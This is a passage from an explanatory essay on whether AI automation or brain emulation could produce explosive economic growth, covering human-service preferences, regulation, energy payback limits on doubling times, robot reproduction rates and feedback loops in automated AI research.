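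Whether their preference would slow growth depends on what people buy as they get richer. If they soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted, they would spend a growing share of their income on human services. Phil Trammell, who appeared with Imas on Patel's podcast, doubts this will happen. He imagines a Mongolian economist of the distant past who knows only about horses, yurts, yogurt and singers. That economist might predict that automation would leave people spending all their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

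Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on human providers for 5–10% of tasks, and they use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 for consumers. Measured output could then rise about 2,000- to 20,000-fold, or 200- to 1,000-fold if workers couldn't move into those tasks. But Imas says economists don't have the data on how demand responds to prices. If σ were one-third and workers couldn't move, output could rise only three- to five-fold. A preference for human service is therefore a serious uncertainty for GDP, but it matters much less for physical output, because hardly anyone cares whether a person made the steel in a bridge.

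### Laws that require a person

A government could create bottleneck tasks by law, for example by forbidding AI from deciding court cases or treating patients without supervision. It could also restrict large training runs, or use intellectual property law to keep data from AI developers.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would prevent explosive growth for decades, because the rewards for breaking or repealing them would be so large. They point out that England once banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers repeatedly got people, machines and blueprints out, and the government eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence that a country would abandon a rule requiring a human judge in every courtroom, which it could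 keep indefinitely without slowing its factories.

Slow permits are a greater threat to industrial growth than tasks only a human mind can do. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Bryan Caplan asks how the world economy could double within a year when it can take a decade to get the permits for a building. He expects many small rules to hold AI back as they have held back nuclear power, and he thinks even a brilliant AI would have a limited ability to persuade regulators.

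Emulation would not get a power station approved any sooner. It also might not satisfy a law that requires a human judge or surgeon, because legislators would have to decide whether an emulated mind counts as a person. If they decided that it does, they might also forbid companies from owning, copying and deleting it. The workforce would then be much harder to expand, and expanding it was the reason for using emulation.

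### Knowledge that machines must learn from data

Much of what workers know isn't written down. An experienced technician may recognise a failing pump by its sound, and a law firm may have its own way of handling a difficult client. An AI system has to learn these things from examples, and companies often produce the examples only by doing the work.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, data from each task can help machines with related tasks. Even so, if capital is fixed, automation can start quickly but always becomes slow. The share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time, so the last tasks take a long time to automate. Machines could do many of them, but people remain cheaper because the machines have had so little practice.

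For example, suppose people's share of tasks fell in inverse proportion to time, from 10% after 10 years to 5% after 20 and 2.5% after 40. With σ = 0 and workers free to move, the limit on output would double between years 10 and 20, and again by year 40. Growth would average 7% a year over the first period and 3.5% over the second. A long tail of hard-to-learn tasks could therefore keep growth fairly ordinary even as full automation got closer.

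If capital can accumulate too, growth becomes explosive even when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. The model gives no estimate in years, so the slow tail could last for five years or fifty. In the model, companies would collect too little data on the hardest tasks, because each company ignores the benefit to everyone else. A government could shorten the tail by paying for machines to practise those tasks early.

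An emulation would have the technician's knowledge without needing any training data. This is the clearest advantage of copying a brain, though the knowledge would go out of date if the copy couldn't learn. Recording professionals at work would capture much of the same knowledge more cheaply, using cameras and screen recordings instead of a complete brain scan. Companies have already begun doing this to train AI systems.

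### The economists' case for modest growth

Many economists expect AI to add little to growth. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*, Acemoglu estimates that it will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 0.7% in total over a decade. The reasoning behind such estimates is that if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that made up 5% of the economy, the overall saving would be only 0.75%. For a large effect, AI would have to take over much more work or do it far more cheaply.

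Acemoglu's figure is based on limited adoption and, as Binder objects, on AI staying at its 2023 level. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists* that the gains also look small because the model assumes "ai will not be doing new things". The estimate may be reasonable for the tools of 2023, but it doesn't cover machines that could do nearly everything.

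An Oxford academic makes a similar argument in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026). Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. The author expects AI to have little effect on care work, construction and hospitality. This conclusion also depends on that assumption, so the calculation would not apply to an economy with robot builders.

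The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas make a stronger argument in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), because they accept that AI will become extremely capable. They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in that time. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich, and a hundred times as rich in 30 years. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline.

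Moll and Imas agree that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion, but they argue that five things would all have to happen:

- Companies automate work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that machines produce.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
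- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

If each had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 8%, but they are probably not independent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that very capable AI would help overcome several obstacles at once, so if one turned out to be easy, the others probably would too. Not every route to rapid growth needs all five, either. Binder's factories double without any new technology, and most of their output goes into building more factories, so consumers don't have to buy it.

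There is a good deal of evidence against the last of the five conditions. The Foundation for American Innovation cites an estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. This is a problem for forecasts that depend on a burst of inventions, which Binder's does not.

Moll and Imas explicitly leave open what might happen by 2080 or 2100, so their case is mainly about timing and measured GDP. It gives good reasons to doubt double-digit growth in the early 2030s, but it doesn't show that a fully automated economy would grow slowly.

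Survey respondents also tend to expect modest growth. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy specialists, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public about AI's effects. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, only the AI specialists expected growth above 4% a year even if AI progressed rapidly. The median forecasts may reflect doubts about how quickly companies would adopt AI as much as doubts about what it could do.

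Forecasters who studied each other's arguments still disagreed about how likely very rapid growth is. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk Magazine, 2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which forecasters estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median AI expert said 25% both before and after reading the other side's arguments, while the median generalist forecaster went from 5% to 2.5%. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the opposing case, and their forecasts still didn't converge. The writer, a sceptic, concludes that the arguments on both sides are too weak to shift people's starting beliefs.

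### The 2026 growth bet

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that Moll and four others made on the question in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 against the other side's $240,000.

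At those odds, MacAskill's side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and Moll's side gains if it is below. The bet doesn't show what probability either side would give. MacAskill could think the chance was 25% or 80%, and Moll could think it was 15% or 1%. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

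The odds are also harder to interpret because, if growth exploded, the winners might be so rich that the money hardly mattered to them. The August bet adjusts the stakes only for inflation. In an earlier bet with Matthew Barnett, Caplan dealt with this problem by tying the stakes to the stock market. Barnett wins $2,000 worth of shares at 2023 prices if world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak in any year before 2043, and otherwise loses $500 worth.

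If Moll wins, that will be only weak evidence that automation could never be enough, because AGI might arrive after 2033, or physical output might grow much faster than GDP. Even if AGI and capable robots arrived in 2030, Binder's first doubling would take four to five years (average growth of 15–19% a year) and end after the deadline. A win for MacAskill would be more informative, because nobody is likely to have emulated a human brain by 2033, so the United States would have reached half the explosive threshold without brain emulation.

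## Could growth go beyond yearly doubling, and would emulation help?

With current production methods, Binder's automated economy doubles about once a year. To double every month, as Hanson forecasts, it would have to grow at a continuous rate of 8.3 a year, and every essential industry would have to produce enough to replace itself within 44 days. Running today's factories nonstop would only cut the doubling time to about six months, even with free labour, so getting from six months to one would require new kinds of machines.

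### Energy payback as a ceiling on growth

A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if everything else were free, panels could not supply the energy for more panels any faster than that. With a payback time of *T*, the growth rate *g* has a ceiling:

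*g* ≤ 1/*T*

The doubling time is therefore at least 0.693 × *T*, or about a week for this panel.

The same limit applies to any industry that needs its own product, such as steel. In a later part of his series, Binder calculates each industry's payback time from the US tables he used before. The electricity industry's payback time is about a month with its present mix of power stations. If the economy replaced fossil fuels with today's solar panels, this would rise to about 1.6 years, and the economy would need at least 1.1 years to double. Including all the other industries raises this minimum doubling time to 1.4 years.

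However, the limit set by a single industry's payback time can be far above the growth rate the whole economy could reach. With today's energy mix, the slowest industry Binder lists is oil and gas extraction, whose payback time of about 40 days would allow a doubling every four weeks. The whole economy would take about seven months to double, because oil wells need steel, steelworks need machines, and each industry has to supply the others as well as itself. Binder's earlier figure was nine and a half months, and the new one is shorter apparently because it leaves out construction delays. Even if energy cost nothing, doubling would take five and a half months, so monthly doubling would require other changes as well as much cheaper energy.

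### Power systems that last only a year

Binder next asks how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy used to build it if engineers designed it for fast reproduction. Better smelters would not help much, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the physically possible minimum energy. Using less material would save the most energy. Today's panels must last 25 years outdoors, but in an economy that doubled every few weeks, one year would be enough.

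His panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. Each square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes about 4 megajoules to make. At an average output of 40 watts, it generates that much energy in a little over a day.

A useful power system also needs cables, converters and storage. With iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the payback time is 10.4 days, and nearly two-thirds of the energy goes into the electrical equipment. The factories that make all this take energy to build too. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have had little time to repay it, so the payback time rises with the growth rate:

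*T* = 10.4 + 154*g*

Here *T* is in days and *g* is growth per day. At its ceiling of 1/*T*, *g* is 0.054, which means a doubling every 13 days.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the power system | 7 days |
| Also the energy to build lightweight new factories | 13 days |
| Also the time to process materials and build the factories | 16 days |
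| The same power system made in today's factories, without delays | 32 days |

Transport would add more delay. Binder compares four designs, with and without batteries and long transmission lines, and finds that the shortest doubling time is between ten days and a month, even if each step in the supply chain adds a delay of up to twelve days.

Several parts of the design are unproven. Nobody yet makes the panel's light-absorbing material, a pair of thin perovskite layers, on the scale required. A catalyst in the batteries has to last a year but has been shown to work only for hundreds of hours. Binder used the AI model Claude to design the lightweight factories and estimate how long they would take to build. Even with today's factories in their place, the last row of the table gives a doubling time of about a month, assuming the new panels and batteries work.

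The growth also couldn't last long. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and these panels would produce about 6,000 if they covered all its land. If their output started at 18 terawatts and doubled every 16 days, they would reach that limit in about four and a half months. They would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine after about six weeks, although seawater contains more iodine and Binder thinks engineers could design a panel without caesium.

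Binder's result is a limit for one industry and doesn't forecast growth for the whole economy. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but that robots, vehicles and chips might, because they need long supply chains and advanced manufacturing. He has no comparable calculation for those products. His work implies that energy doesn't clearly rule out monthly doubling, but it doesn't show whether a chip factory could reproduce itself in a month.

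### Could machines reproduce as fast as animals?

In their research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots could eventually double in number every few days or weeks. They base this partly on how fast living things reproduce. Some bacteria double within hours, but may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can grow from two to about 200 in eight days in good conditions, doubling roughly once a day. Rats, a more cautious comparison, double in about six weeks.

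These examples show that complicated bodies can reproduce quickly, but animals have a large advantage. Laboratory flies eat food that somebody else has made, whereas an industrial economy has to produce its own materials and power. Algae make their own food from sunlight and can double in a couple of hours, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances. Davidson and Hadshar treat doubling in days or weeks as the fastest growth that technology might allow, and say people might choose to expand more slowly.

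Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how quickly robots would approach this limit. In many industries, costs fall as cumulative production rises. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its doubling time halves, and three times if robots improve at the same rate as the whole economy. The table applies these rates to all output, starting from a doubling time of one year.

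| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Growth in output before monthly doubling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12-fold | 1.3 years |
| 3 | about 1,700-fold | 4 years |
| 5 | about 250,000-fold | 6.6 years |

The growth in the lower two rows would run into the limit on land. Binder's panels could supply at most about 330 times today's power, so if energy use grew in proportion to output, the economy would run out of land for panels before it reached monthly doubling. It would have to use energy much more efficiently or find another source.

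Davidson and Hadshar find more room for improvement because they start with fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, which could multiply a billionfold before they needed more than 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That starting point is reasonable for robots, but the world already has many steelworks and power stations, so this equipment has far fewer doublings left in which to improve. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that another kind of equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold back growth. Their most optimistic case also gives a doubling time of under a second, which shows that extending these trends so far is unreliable. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the natural resources that might limit it.

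### When does automated research feed on itself?

Either AI systems or emulated scientists could do the research needed to invent these machines. Growth models that automate enough of both production and research predict explosive growth, as *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) also finds, but they don't give a date or a top speed. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how strong the feedback is in AI research, where automation is furthest along.

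In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI systems did all AI research. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. Each round would go faster than the last only if doubling research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency, which means that *r*, the return to research, is above 1.

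For the US economy as a whole, *r* is only about a third, but Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates are based on limited data and apply to AI research after full automation, which hasn't happened.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They assume *r* is about 1, so self-sustaining progress would require those 4.5 points to double research productivity, a gain of roughly 15%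 per point.

The actual gain seems to be about 9% per point, so doubling software efficiency raises research productivity by only about 50%. The 9% estimate is based on reports from Anthropic engineers, who said AI made them four times as productive after models had improved by 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, so even 9% may be too high. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so the feedback could become self-sustaining soon.

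Revenue could also strengthen the feedback loop, because better AI earns more money to pay for chips and data. In the fuller version of the model, the effects of these loops add together, so AI progress could accelerate even if software improvements alone weren't enough. The extra loops would be slower, however, because building chips takes time.

### Experiments and construction

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. A software-only explosion appears to be impossible if useful experiments have to grow as fast as the largest models, but it may be possible if small experiments predict the results of large ones well enough. Chan's group considers the evidence mixed. Training a leading model can also take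 three months or more, however quickly researchers decide what to train.

Faster progress in AI might not lead to faster progress in industry. AI systems could become extremely good at work whose results a computer can check, such as programming, while improving slowly at messier tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

Industrial research is slower because its experiments involve physical equipment, so Davidson and Hadshar expect physical technology to improve more slowly than AI. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but making millions of copies of a new robot would take years. They guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI software.

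*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) defines the *generation time* as the time needed to complete one round of improvement. It might be seconds for a change to the software around an AI model, months for training a better model, and decades for replacing today's chip-making technology. Ord shows that growth can't become infinitely fast unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, which he considers very unlikely. If the generation time has a minimum and each round improves the technology by a fixed percentage, growth speeds up for a while and then settles at a steady rate. It could still get faster if each round brought a larger percentage improvement than the last.

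### Would minds running 1,000 times faster help?

An emulation might run about twice as fast as a human on today's chips, but suppose much better hardware allowed the 1,000 times human speed that Hanson imagines.

With fixed production methods, such speed would make little difference. Binder's free-labour case sets an upper limit on what better minds could save on labour. In factories running emergency hours, making robots and computing free shortens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to just under ten. Fast minds could also plan construction more quickly, but even removing every construction delay would cut the doubling time in Binder's fuller estimate only from 14 months to 12.

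Emulations couldn't remove every delay, because many industrial processes take a fixed amount of time. A new aluminium smelter has to warm up slowly or its lining will crack, and refining a batch of copper takes about a week. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, that week would feel like 19 years. Pausing the emulation during the wait would save computing power but wouldn't produce the copper any sooner.

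Fast minds would be more useful for inventing new production methods. As an invented example, suppose each new generation of factory equipment takes a year to design and six months to build and test, and halves the economy's doubling time. Four generations would cut the doubling time from a year to about three weeks.

| Speed of the designers | Time to design each generation | Time for four generations |
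|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1 year | 6 years |
| 1,000 times human speed | 9 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 times human speed | 53 minutes | 2 years |

In this example, fast minds would bring rapid growth forward by four years. But the final doubling time would be three weeks in every case, because it depends on the machines. Speeding up the designers further would gain almost nothing unless they also found ways to build and test equipment more quickly. Good simulations might replace some tests, but it is hard to check properly in a week whether a battery will last a year.

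When each step in a long chain of reasoning depends on the last, one emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would finish sooner than 1,000 emulations running at human speed.

AI systems could supply most of this research without any emulations. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match human experts at about today's running costs, the chips one leading company has now could do the work of at least several million top researchers. The largest known data centre could run about 75 emulations. Emulated scientists would therefore be worth their cost only if they had something the AI systems lacked, such as judgement about which experiments to try. When each test of a new factory takes six months, a few emulated scientists with good judgement might save years of failed experiments, even if they thought no faster than the people they were copied from.
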